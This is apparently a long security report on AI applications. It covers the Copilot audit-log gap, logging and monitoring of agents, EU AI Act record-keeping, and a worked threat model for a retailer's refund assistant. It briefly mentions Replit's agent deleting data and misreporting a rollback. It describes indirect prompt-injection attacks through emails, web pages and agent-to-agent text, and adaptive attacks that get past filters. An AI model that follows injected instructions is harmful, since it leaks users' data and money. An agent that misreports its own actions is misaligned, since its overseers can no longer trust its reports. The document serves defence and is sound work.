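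Conventional defences also solve only part of the problem at NEAR AI. An operator can't block the requests that a server exists to answer, and some flaws are in the functions that handle those requests. One of the July flaws was in SGLang's ordinary chat function, where a user could supply an image address that made the server fetch internal files instead. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections would limit what an attacker could reach on other machines through such a flaw, but not what they could read on the server itself.

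An operator could run a separate copy of the engine for each customer, so that a break-in exposes only one customer's requests. However, each copy needs its own expensive processor memory to hold the model, and providers keep prices down by having many customers share a copy. An operator could instead reserve separate copies for customers with the most sensitive data, who are also the most likely to pay for them.

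## Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing audit records

After a break-in, a company can tell its customers only what its records show. NEAR AI could identify people whose account details the attacker had downloaded, but not those whose confidential requests the attacker might have read. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot customers had an audit log, a record of who had opened which files, but didn't know it was incomplete.

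In some cases, Copilot read a file and described its contents to an employee, but the audit log did not record which file it had used. A dishonest employee could cause this gap on purpose. Zack Korman, who found the flaw while working for the security-training company Pistachio, describes it in the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He came across it on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature that depended on the log. Because he hadn't been looking for a flaw, he concluded that ordinary users could also cause the gap by accident.

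Accounts differ slightly on how much was missing. Korman describes an empty log, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. An investigator could at least tell from such an entry that the employee had used Copilot.

### A fix without a notice

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although nobody had told Korman that a fix was under way. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August, 44 days after his report, and that he could publish from 18 August.

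By then the problem was at least a year old. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Korman learned of that earlier report only later. Anyone who heard the talk could have exploited the gap for the next year.

Korman asked when Microsoft would give the flaw a CVE number. Microsoft answered that it assigns one when customers need to act to protect themselves, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy. According to heise online, Microsoft had promised numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. It had also given EchoLeak a number after fixing that flaw on its own servers. Microsoft then told Korman that it had rated his flaw "important" rather than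 "critical". He concedes that the policy allows this but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft's first answer makes sense for most flaws in a cloud service, because customers have nothing left to do after the fix. Here, the fix made later records more reliable, but customers may already have used the earlier, incomplete ones to settle a dismissal, a lawsuit or a privacy complaint. Korman gives the example of American health organisations that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. They had good reason to review old cases, but wouldn't know that without a notice.

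Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with one request and found the files listed in the log, but one request is too few to estimate how often entries are still missing. An organisation could ask Copilot about 100 known files, using different applications and kinds of request, and check that the log lists each one. If all 100 appeared, the true failure rate for such requests would probably be below about 3%.

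Nobody has named a victim. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a risk that could cause harm. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because a victim would have needed the missing audit entries to discover the loss.

### An investigation with nothing in the log

Suppose a sales manager leaves a manufacturer in June 2025 and joins a competitor, which soon starts to undercut her old employer. The employer suspects that she took its confidential price list, which she had permission to read. An investigator searches the audit log for her last month and finds no entry for the file.

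The absence of an entry is good evidence that she did not open the list herself, because the flaw affected only access through Copilot. But she may have asked Copilot what was in it. Suppose the investigator put the chance of that at 20% before checking the log. If the log were complete, the chance would now be zero. If it missed half of such accesses, the chance would fall only to 11%. There was a 10% chance that she asked and the log missed it, and an 80% chance that she never asked, which gives 0.10 ÷ 0.90. If she knew how to avoid leaving an entry, the chance would still be 20%.

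Korman does not estimate how many accesses the log missed, so the investigator can't choose between these figures. If the manager is innocent, the gap also prevents her from using the log to clear herself.

The investigator may also be able to use the compliance records of Copilot conversations that Microsoft 365 keeps in the user's mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros could decode Copilot's full answers from them. If the employer still had the manager's records, the investigator could search the answers for prices. heise online warns that some past accesses are no longer traceable, but this may be too pessimistic where these records survive. Few people would look there, though, if they believed the audit log was complete.

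### What a record of an AI action should contain

An investigator needs more than the name of the file. The table compares a fuller list of what they need with the fields Microsoft now documents as common in Copilot's audit records.

| What to record | What an investigator can do with it | Common fields in Copilot's audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when | Connect the action to a person and to other logs | User, time and application |
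| What content the application retrieved, and from where | Find an outsider's text and the private data that was in the same prompt | Name, location and sensitivity label of each item; whether Microsoft detected an injection in it |
| Model and instruction version | Repeat the run under the same conditions | Model name and version; agent version |
| Tool call and its arguments | See what the action would affect, such as the recipient of an email | Names and versions of plug-ins, but no arguments |
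| Approval | Find out who allowed the action and what they saw first | None listed |
| Result | See what changed | Success or failure for each item, but not the text of the answer |

Recording a web page's address may not be enough, because the page's author can change it after an agent has read it. The application can save the text itself or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. An approval record should include what the person saw on the screen. The logged result of an action should come from the system that carried it out, because a log of the agent's own messages would preserve mistakes like the one Replit's agent made about the rollback.

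Microsoft advises developers of AI systems to log prompts, responses, the origin of retrieved content, and each tool call with its arguments and the permissions in force. Copilot's general audit log contains less by design. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the log holds only metadata, which is details about a conversation rather than its text. Investigators can collect the text through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for gathering evidence in legal cases, but must then match it to the audit record.

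### Why a log of web requests is not enough

Many operators already log every request their servers receive and send. Microsoft describes an injection that would be very hard to find in such a log, because there are no errors and every component is working normally. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent follows the instructions and forwards sensitive documents to an outsider.

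A log of web requests might contain four lines for this episode: the user's message, the call to the research agent, the fetch of the page, and the call to the mail service. Each line would have a time, an address and a success code. The same four lines could appear if the user had asked the agent to read the page and send the documents. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the user typed, what was on the page, and what the model asked the mail service to do. Request logs often leave out all of this. Microsoft makes a similar point about jailbreaks, where the user has logged in properly, the traffic is normal, and only the meaning of the words is hostile.

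The origin of text can also get lost when it passes between agents. The email agent received the hidden instructions from the research agent, which it treated as a trusted source. If the log names only the research agent, it doesn't show that the instructions came from the web page. The application therefore has to keep the text labelled with its original source as it passes between components.

Some attacks are spread over several messages, each harmless by itself. Microsoft recommends giving each conversation a single identifier and linking records for as long as the system's memory lasts. Otherwise an investigator might have a complete record of the day an agent leaked a file but no way to find the message that planted the instruction a month earlier.

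Even a complete record gives only the order of events. To test whether the page caused the leak, the investigator can rerun the same prompt with the tools disconnected, both with and without the hidden text. Each version needs several runs because models don't always give the same answer. If the model tried to forward the documents in 14 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the page would almost certainly be the cause. The test requires the exact prompt, instructions and model version, so it may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

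Ordinary logs are enough to investigate some attacks on AI products. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft because the attacker sent normal database queries, whose meaning was clear from their text.

### The case for monitoring the whole system

Good records can help stop an attack only if somebody examines them in time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect failures and compromises during normal operation, because all substantial software has defects and nobody can give firm guarantees about a model whose output varies. They want an equivalent, for LLM applications, of endpoint detection and response, the established practice of watching a company's computers for signs of a break-in and acting on them. They consider the lack of such monitoring a bigger obstacle to trustworthy AI products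 than the limits of the models.

Zhang and colleagues divide the threats into 14 categories:

- **Manipulation of the model:** prompt injection, adversarial inputs that evade filters, and gradual manipulation of responses over several steps.
- **Overload:** requests or loops that use up computing power.
- **Poisoning:** tampering with the data a live system learns from, or with the live model itself.
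- **Leaks:** disclosure of sensitive data, mixing of data between customers or sessions, and recovery of training data.
- **Theft and loss of origin:** copying a deployed model, and removing the watermarks that identify AI output.
- **Unreliable or improper use:** changes in behaviour over time, misinformation, and misuse of the application.

For each category, they list ways an attack could happen and signs to record. They assign the signs to eight stages of a request, from the user's first prompt to the delivery of the answer. Some of these signs are much more useful than others.

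| Threat | Sign proposed by Zhang and colleagues | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A tool returns commands where the application expected data | A customer's email contains an ordinary request |
| Overload | One prompt sets off an unusual number of tool calls | The user asked for a large piece of research |
| Leak of sensitive data | A retrieved document is outside the user's access rights | The list of permissions is out of date |
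| Mixing of customers' data | A marker planted in one customer's data appears in another's answer | Almost none, if the marker is unique |
| Misuse | A high-impact action has no recorded approval | A manager gave approval outside the system |

The signs in the last three rows can be checked against a fixed rule, and even a false alarm would probably reveal a fault that needs fixing. The signs in the first two rows require a judgement about what the user or the sender meant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate instruction may look the same as a malicious one. Microsoft's classifier, for example, failed to distinguish EchoLeak's email from a legitimate one.

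They also consider three alternatives to monitoring. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system before or after release, covers only the attacks that the testers think of. Guardrails, which filter inputs, outputs or actions, may miss an attack spread over several stages. Training a model to be safer helps, but no model is perfect. These are fair reasons to add monitoring to the other defences, but they don't show that monitoring catches what the others miss. Monitoring would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the data left as Copilot's answer appeared on the screen. At best, it could have limited how many more employees lost data in the same way.

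Zhang and colleagues present no experiment, so they don't measure how many attacks their signs would detect, how many false alarms they would cause, or what the monitoring would cost to run. Their thresholds, such as a similarity above 0.99 between successive queries, are illustrations. They also exclude flaws rooted in conventional software, which leaves out much of what happened at Salesloft and NEAR AI. An operator that followed the paper would still need ordinary security monitoring for stolen tokens and vulnerable servers.

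### How many alarms would be real

False alarms matter because attacks are a tiny share of what agents do. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. These rates are only a rough guide, because the classifier judges single actions before they happen and doesn't search records for attacks. If a company's agents took a million actions a month, ten of them hostile, a monitor with the same error rates would detect about nine of the ten and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Staff would have to review roughly 450 alarms for each real attack they found.

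Zhang and colleagues suggest running lightweight, fixed checks on everything and using a model only for risky or doubtful cases. They want to avoid delays, but a good second check would also reduce the alarms that reach a person. An operator can also look for combinations of events. Microsoft's playbook for investigating activity in Copilot and its Azure AI services starts with who used a system and when, then covers what the system accessed, and only then the alerts. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a search for an alert about a stolen credential and a request to list keys within the same hour. Together, these events suggest that someone is using the credential to gain further access, though either alone could be routine or minor.

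Defenders can also learn what is normal for each agent and raise an alarm when its behaviour changes. Microsoft suggests tracking the number of tool calls, the amount of material retrieved and the number of tokens used. This is much better suited to detecting theft of computing power than to detecting an attack like EchoLeak, which needed only one retrieved email and one extra image request.

An operator can test its monitoring by planting harmless injections in documents its agents will read, with instructions to contact a server the operator controls. It can then count how many attempts the monitor detects and measure how long staff take to respond. The test would be more convincing if people who had not designed the monitor wrote the injections. Microsoft recommends testing before release whether staff can detect an indirect injection from the logs and reconstruct it fully. It says a system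 that fails may not be ready for production.

### Privacy and cost

A log of every prompt and answer would make investigations much easier, but it can also leak, as DeepSeek's did. Splunk gives two reasons to keep this text out of a general audit log: administrators could read private conversations, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect company secrets from them. Zhang and colleagues also treat logs as a possible source of leaks, and propose measuring the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before saving them.

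Detailed records can also create legal work. If a log lists every file that Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot read them only briefly while looking for an answer, a point Office 365 for IT Pros credits to the law firm Redgrave. This is a good reason to set a deletion date for the records in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving gaps in them, because a company may need the same records to defend itself.

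Storage is probably not the main expense. If the full text of each run took up 80 kilobytes, a million runs would fill 80 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Having another model read all of it would cost far more, and could slow the application if the check had to finish before the answer appeared. Vendors may also charge for the records. Microsoft's standard service includes audit logs for its own AI products, but for some AI applications from other companies, customers must turn logging on and pay per record. Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. Pistachio notes that a US senator had already criticised Microsoft for charging extra for audit logs, which the senator called an essential security feature.

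Keeping metadata and text apart, as Microsoft does, works only if investigators can reliably match the two. Hashes reduce the privacy problem further, because the operator doesn't need to keep a copy of a document to check later whether it is the one the model read. But a hash is of little use if an attacker has deleted the original email. The full text is worth keeping longer for actions such as sending a file outside the company or deleting records, because investigators are most likely to need it in those cases.

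### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

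The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period in the Act.

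Whether a product is high-risk depends largely on its use. An assistant that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that summarises email usually would not, so Article 12 may not apply to many of the applications in the recent cases. According to the appliedAI Institute, the Act also doesn't specify which data to record. A provider could therefore keep logs for years and discover only after a prompt injection that they don't include the retrieved text or the arguments of a tool call.

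EU data-protection law still applies to personal data that organisations process to meet the AI Act's requirements, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even under this duty, a provider that logs prompts containing names or medical details needs a lawful reason to keep them, and has to delete them when that reason no longer applies.

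## A worked threat model for a customer-service assistant

The EU AI Act leaves providers to decide what their systems should record, and a sensible choice depends on what could go wrong with the product. This section uses an invented retailer whose assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Its developers can work through Adam Shostack's four questions, and AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* lists the documents they should have after each one. All figures about the retailer are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

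### What are we working on?

AWS asks the team to write down how data moves through the application, what it assumes about users, and why it made its main design decisions. The retailer gets 10,000 emails and pays 300 refunds a day. In its first design, one model does nearly everything:

1. The mail server receives an email. **Untrusted text enters here**, because anyone can write to the address and can forge the sender's name.
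2. A filter looks for prompt injections and holds suspicious emails for staff.
3. The application adds the email to its standing instructions and sends both to a model on the retailer's own inference server.
4. The model requests an order, and a tool fetches it with an access token that opens every customer's records. **Untrusted text can enter here too**, because customers write their own delivery notes.
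5. The model decides whether a refund is due. A second tool pays the original card or emails a store-credit code to any address.
6. The model writes a reply, and a third tool sends it.
7. Every component writes to a log. **Copies of the untrusted text and the personal data collect here.**

The delivery notes are easy to miss because they come from the retailer's own database. For this reason, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. The team should also record that it runs its own inference server to keep customers' emails away from other companies, because this choice makes the retailer responsible for the server's security.

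Microsoft advises starting with what needs protecting and asking which actions the system should never take. The retailer wants to protect its customers' records, its money and the accuracy of its replies. It decides that the assistant must never show an order to anyone except the customer who placed it, or send money anywhere except the card used for the purchase. The first design allows both of these actions, because the order tool can open any record and the refund tool can send store credit to a stranger.

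### What can go wrong?

AWS writes each threat as one sentence with a fixed order: the source of the threat, what it needs beforehand, what it can do, the result, and the assets that suffer. The retailer's team writes five:

- **Injection by email.** An outsider with the customer-service address can send hidden instructions to look up other people's orders and issue store credit, which leads to disclosure and theft, negatively impacting customers' privacy and the retailer's money.
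- **Stolen token.** A thief with a copy of the order tool's access token can export records from another computer, which leads to a mass leak of names, addresses and purchases, negatively impacting customers' privacy.
- **Exposed logs.** A stranger with the web address of an unprotected log store can read its contents, which leads to the disclosure of emails and prompts, negatively impacting customers' privacy and any account whose password appears there.
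- **Inference server flaw.** An attacker with network access to the inference server and knowledge of a flaw in its software can run programs on it, which leads to the theft of prompts and perhaps a break-in to other systems, negatively impacting customers' privacy and the service itself.
- **Mistaken bulk refund.** The assistant, with authority to pay refunds and a newly updated model, can mistake questions about late parcels for reports of lost ones, which leads to thousands of unearned refunds, negatively impacting the retailer's money.

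The first four resemble EchoLeak, the Drift thefts, DeepSeek's open database and the NEAR AI break-in. Like the deletion at Replit, the bulk refund involves no attacker. A team that thinks only about hackers would probably leave it out, which is why Microsoft wants threat models to cover accidents too.

For the most serious threats, AWS suggests also listing the steps of the attack. An injection has to reach the assistant, pass the filter, get the model to follow it and trigger a harmful tool call. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide defences into those that keep attackers from reaching a target, those that make it harder to exploit and those that limit the damage. The retailer can do little to keep attackers away, because the assistant's job is to read email from the public.

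### How many hostile emails get through

Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile. The retailer then receives one hostile email a day. If the filter stops 95% of these, about 18 get through each year (365 × 0.05), or one every 20 days.

The model may ignore some of those. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. At those rates, 18 emails a year would produce roughly between one success every 11 years and three every two years.

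But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 138 attempts give about an even chance that at least one works. At 8.5%, eight attempts are enough. Once a wording works, the attacker can also send it a thousand times in an afternoon, so an average of 18 a year is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

The filter's 95% is an even weaker assumption. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used programs that revise an attack after each failure, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model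 trained to resist injections had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of the revised attacks succeeded against it.

Four of the defences were filters like the retailer's. Three failed in more than 90% of test cases, and the best, PIGuard, failed in 71%. At that rate, 259 hostile emails would get past the retailer's filter each year. This estimate is rough, because a test case counted as a failure if the attacker eventually found a wording that worked. The attacking program also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a customer would not. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of what a retailer receives.

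*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacking program much less help, with only six rounds of revision for each target and feedback only on whether an injection had worked. A fraudster who writes to the retailer would know about as much, because they would see whether the store credit arrived. PIGuard stopped every attack in the fixed set, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model.

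The risk also depended on how much the user left to the agent. When the user's request specified the action and all its details, 17.3% of the revised attacks got past PIGuard and worked, compared with 54.2% when the request left the action itself to outside content. The retailer's first design is in the more dangerous group because its standing instruction amounts to "deal with this email".

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but none is immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models follow fewer than 1% of the injections carried over from a public competition. The team then had 16 AI agents share notes as they refined an injection, making up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant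 of the seven models tested, resisted the attack in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each did so in only one.

In these scenarios the attacker wanted a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous. The test is especially relevant to the retailer because a refund is also an ordinary action. The most successful attacking model was good at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. An email could similarly present another customer's order as something the assistant must check before processing a return.

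For their main test, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround Google's models, so the results are for the models alone. In a smaller test with those defences on, an attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the least resistant Gemini model in the main test, in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. A filter and a good model together would stop most attacks on the retailer, but the design still has to limit what one successful email can do.

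### Limiting what one email can do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that injections will sometimes work. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with outsiders. An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as issuing a refund the customer isn't owed.

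The retailer's first design has all three abilities, and removing any one of them would either limit what the assistant can do or require many more staff. If the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, it couldn't serve the public. Without access to orders, it could explain the returns policy but not find a parcel. If a person had to approve every reply, checking 10,000 a day at a minute each would take 167 hours, the work of about 21 people.

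The team can instead divide the work so that no single model session has all three abilities. One model, the reader, receives the email but has no tools. It fills in a form with an order number and one of eight request types, such as "where is my parcel" or "item damaged". Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the sender's address and fetches only that order. A refund service, also ordinary code, checks whether the order qualifies and can pay only the original card. Another model, the writer, drafts the reply from the form and a few fields of the order. It never receives the email or the delivery notes, and its reply goes to the address on the customer's account.

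An attacker who completely controlled the reader could still choose only an order number and a request type. If they named someone else's order, the code would reject it. If they also forged that customer's address, any refund and reply would go to the real customer. A successful injection would therefore gain the attacker almost nothing they couldn't get by asking for a refund.

In the first design, one email could have produced store credit for 1,000 orders, which would cost $59,000 at an average refund of $59. The new design limits automatic refunds to less than $50 each and one per order, so 18 successful emails a year would cost less than $900.

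This safer design makes the assistant less helpful. A customer who writes that a leaking bottle has ruined a school bag will get a reply about a damaged bottle, with no mention of the bag. Emails that fit none of the eight types go to staff, and each percentage point of emails handled this way adds 100 a day, or five hours of work at three minutes each. The retailer could add more request types, but each would need its own rules in code.

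Ma and colleagues measured this trade-off for general-purpose agents. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that restrict an agent's actions, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most seven percentage points, though some of the same researchers developed ROPE. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

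The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of completed tasks, by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agent needed. Restricting actions should prevent fewer tasks for a retailer's assistant than it did for these agents, since the retailer knows in advance nearly everything its assistant has to do.

Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. The bulk refund could happen without breaking the rule if the reader misread honest emails from customers.

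### What are we going to do about it?

AWS recommends at least one preventive and one detective control for each threat. The table adds a test of whether they work.

| Threat | Preventive control | Detective control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection by email | The reader has no tools, and code fetches only the sender's own orders | Alert when a sender repeatedly triggers the filter or names other people's orders | A tester fills in the reader's form by hand and tries to open another customer's order |
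| Stolen token | The token opens one order at a time and works only from the retailer's own servers | Alert on any use from another address or any attempt to list orders | Copy the token to an outside computer and try to export records |
| Exposed logs | The log store accepts no connections from the internet, and the application removes tokens and card numbers before writing | Daily scan from outside for open databases, and an alert on bulk reading | Send an email with a fake card number, then search every log for it |
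| Inference server flaw | The server can connect only to the application, and staff install security updates promptly | Alert on any new program or blocked outgoing connection | Try to reach the order database from the server and check that the alert arrives |
| Mistaken bulk refund | The refund service checks the courier's record and stops after 40 automatic refunds in an hour | Alert when one reason for refunds becomes unusually common | Run last week's emails through the new model with payments disconnected |

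AWS suggests that the team may want to start with controls that help against several threats. Restricting the token to one order at a time limits the damage from an injection, a stolen token, or an intruder who reaches the order system through the inference server. The refund service also has to check every request, even one with a genuine token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take.

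The limit of 40 refunds an hour matters most when no staff are monitoring the assistant. Suppose 2,000 customers a day ask where their parcel is, and the updated model labels every question as a report of a lost parcel. Without the limit, refunds at $59 each would cost $118,000 in a day. With it, the service would pay at most 40 automatic refunds, worth $2,360, and then wait for a person to restart it. The courier check should prevent most of those 40 as well. But genuine refunds may also reach the limit after Christmas, so staff would have to raise it in advance or let customers wait.

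### Which refunds need approval

If a person spends a minute on each of the 300 daily refunds, approval takes five hours. Most refunds are small, so the retailer can save much of that time by reviewing only the larger ones. Assume 210 refunds are below $50 and average $20, 75 are between $50 and $200 and average $100, and 15 are larger and average $400. Refunds then total $17,700 a day.

| Refunds that need approval | Reviews a day | Staff time | Share of money reviewed |
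|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 5 hours | 100% |
| $50 and above | 90 | 1.5 hours | 76% |
| Above $200 | 15 | 15 minutes | 34% |

The retailer chooses the $50 threshold because it saves 70% of the review work and still covers about three-quarters of the money. With fewer routine requests, reviewers may also stay more attentive than Anthropic's testers did. Raising the threshold to $200 would save another 75 minutes a day but leave $11,700 a day without review.

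A fraudster who knows a fixed threshold can keep each claim just below it. Here, they could claim $49 one week and $49 again the next. The refund service therefore also needs a limit per customer, such as $100 in automatic refunds a year, with a person deciding on any claim that would exceed it.

Staff also have to approve a second refund on the same order, a restart after the hourly limit, and any change to the limits. Refunds to a different card are not on the list because the service can't make them. For each request, the reviewer sees the order, the courier's record and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken directly from the retailer's systems. The customer's email appears separately, marked as the customer's claim.

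### What to log, and for how long

The retailer needs enough detail to reconstruct a refund, but it doesn't need to keep every email for as long as it keeps its accounts. The retention periods here are assumptions, and a real company would have to check them against its legal duties.

| Record | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Time, order number, request type, model version, refund, rule applied, and who approved it | 13 months |
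| Full text | The email, both prompts and both models' output | 14 days |
| Full text of disputed or suspicious cases | The same, plus what the reviewer saw | Until the case closes |
| Tokens, passwords and full card numbers | None | Never stored |

Keeping refund records for thirteen months lets staff compare this December's refunds with last December's. If the retailer kept the full text of emails for 14 days, an intruder who got into the log store once would find about 140,000 of them, compared with 3.65 million if it kept them for a year. The 14-day limit achieves little if the original emails stay in the customer-service mailbox for years, so it has to cover the mailbox too.

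Keeping the full text for 14 days relies on someone noticing an attack within that time. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's records, so the full text would only just have still been available. Salesloft's intruder was active for about five months. An investigator who started that late would have only the action records, which would still show every refund but not the wording of the emails that led to them.

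### Did we do a good job?

The test for injection by email matters because it assumes the attack has already succeeded. The tester takes the reader's place and submits any output an attacker might want from it. If the code still blocks access to another customer's order, that protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections. The team could run this test automatically before every release, much as AWS turns its own threat models into automated tests.

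The team should also test the filter and the models, but interpret the results cautiously. If none of 300 injected emails makes the reader fill in a false form, the true failure rate for emails like those is probably below 1%, but this reveals little about wordings that nobody tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove it is sound. In selected scenarios from their study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. The retailer would therefore benefit from paying a few skilled people to attack the assistant, and it should tell them how the defences work.

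The assistant's replies should give no hint of the filter's verdict or the reader's reasoning, because either could help an attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacking agents see a model's reasoning, resistance fell from 73% to 61% for one model and from 100% to 92% for another.

AWS also asks whether the process worked. The people who build and run the assistant should own the document, with support from the security team, and afterwards discuss what they missed. In this case, they would probably notice that the first design broke two of the retailer's rules, and that nobody saw this until someone wrote the rules down.

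### What each framework adds

Several published frameworks offer questions the team could use for its threat model, and they differ in what they help people notice.

| Framework | Most useful for | Main gap for this retailer |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Checking every component for six kinds of attack | Little about AI in particular, or about accidents |
| OWASP's list for LLM applications | Finding common risks that the team forgot | Doesn't show how the parts of this product connect |
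| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Agents with memory, or agents that work together | The assistant has neither |
| MITRE ATLAS | Working out the steps of an attack and finding mitigations | Concerned with attackers, so it won't suggest the bulk refund |
| Microsoft's guidance | Choosing assets, forbidden actions and priorities | No detailed catalogue of attacks |

STRIDE, an older method for ordinary software, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst applying "spoofing" to the mail server would consider forged senders. "Repudiation" means that someone can deny what they did, so the analyst would check whether the log could prove who asked for a refund.

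The five threat statements have two gaps when compared with the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, whose ten entries are given by SC Media. To cover "unbounded consumption", the retailer should add a statement about someone who sends huge emails to run up its computing costs. To cover "misinformation", it should add one about the writer promising a refund that the refund service has refused.

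OWASP (2026) checked experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents when it ranked the entries. "Excessive agency", which covers harm from giving an AI system too much power to act, is now third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Its high rank supports the decision to take the tools away from the reader. But incident records are incomplete, so a low rank is weak evidence that a risk is small.

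OWASP released its separate list for agentic applications in December 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names categories including tampering with an agent's memory and insecure communication between agents. These would become relevant if the retailer let the assistant remember earlier conversations. Aikido summarises the list's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task safely requires.

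Microsoft advises setting priorities by a threat's impact alone and using likelihood only to choose the response. Security teams often multiply impact by likelihood instead, which can push a rare disaster down the list. At 3.65 million emails a year, even a failure that occurs once in a million emails happens about every 100 days. However, a small team may have more high-impact threats than it can address, and likelihood is then a reasonable way to choose among them.

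The frameworks work well together. Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to every component of their healthcare assistant, then combined entries from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list with conventional threats. The retailer could start with Microsoft's questions about assets, apply STRIDE to the data flow, and use OWASP's list to look for threats it missed. It could use MITRE ATLAS only for the one or two threats that need detailed attack steps. The extra controls that result have drawbacks, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists added complexity, slower responses and more work for reviewers.

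### Events that should trigger a review

There is good evidence that a written threat model can go out of date quickly, and a common objection is that this makes it not worth the effort. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacking agents used the same model, but in only 34% when they used the newer Gemini 4 Argon. A retailer using Gemini 3.8 Flash could have changed nothing and still found that its test results no longer applied.

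Not everything in the model ages at that rate. The filter's 95% could be wrong within weeks, but a refund service that can pay only the original card works the same way however persuasive the injection is. This is another reason to rely on limits in code. For the rest, AWS recommends naming in advance the events that will start a review, such as new information about threats or a feature that changes data flows, access checks or logging. The retailer could use these:

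- **A new model, prompt or filter.** The team reruns last week's emails and the injection tests before release.
- **A new tool, data source or request type.** The team redraws the data flow. If the writer could see photographs that customers attach, for example, untrusted content would reach a model that also has private data and can send replies.
- **A flaw or break-in at a supplier.** Staff check the same day whether the retailer uses the affected software, and replace any tokens the supplier holds.
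- **A newly published attack on a similar product.** The team tries it on the assistant, as Microsoft's customers might have done after EchoLeak.
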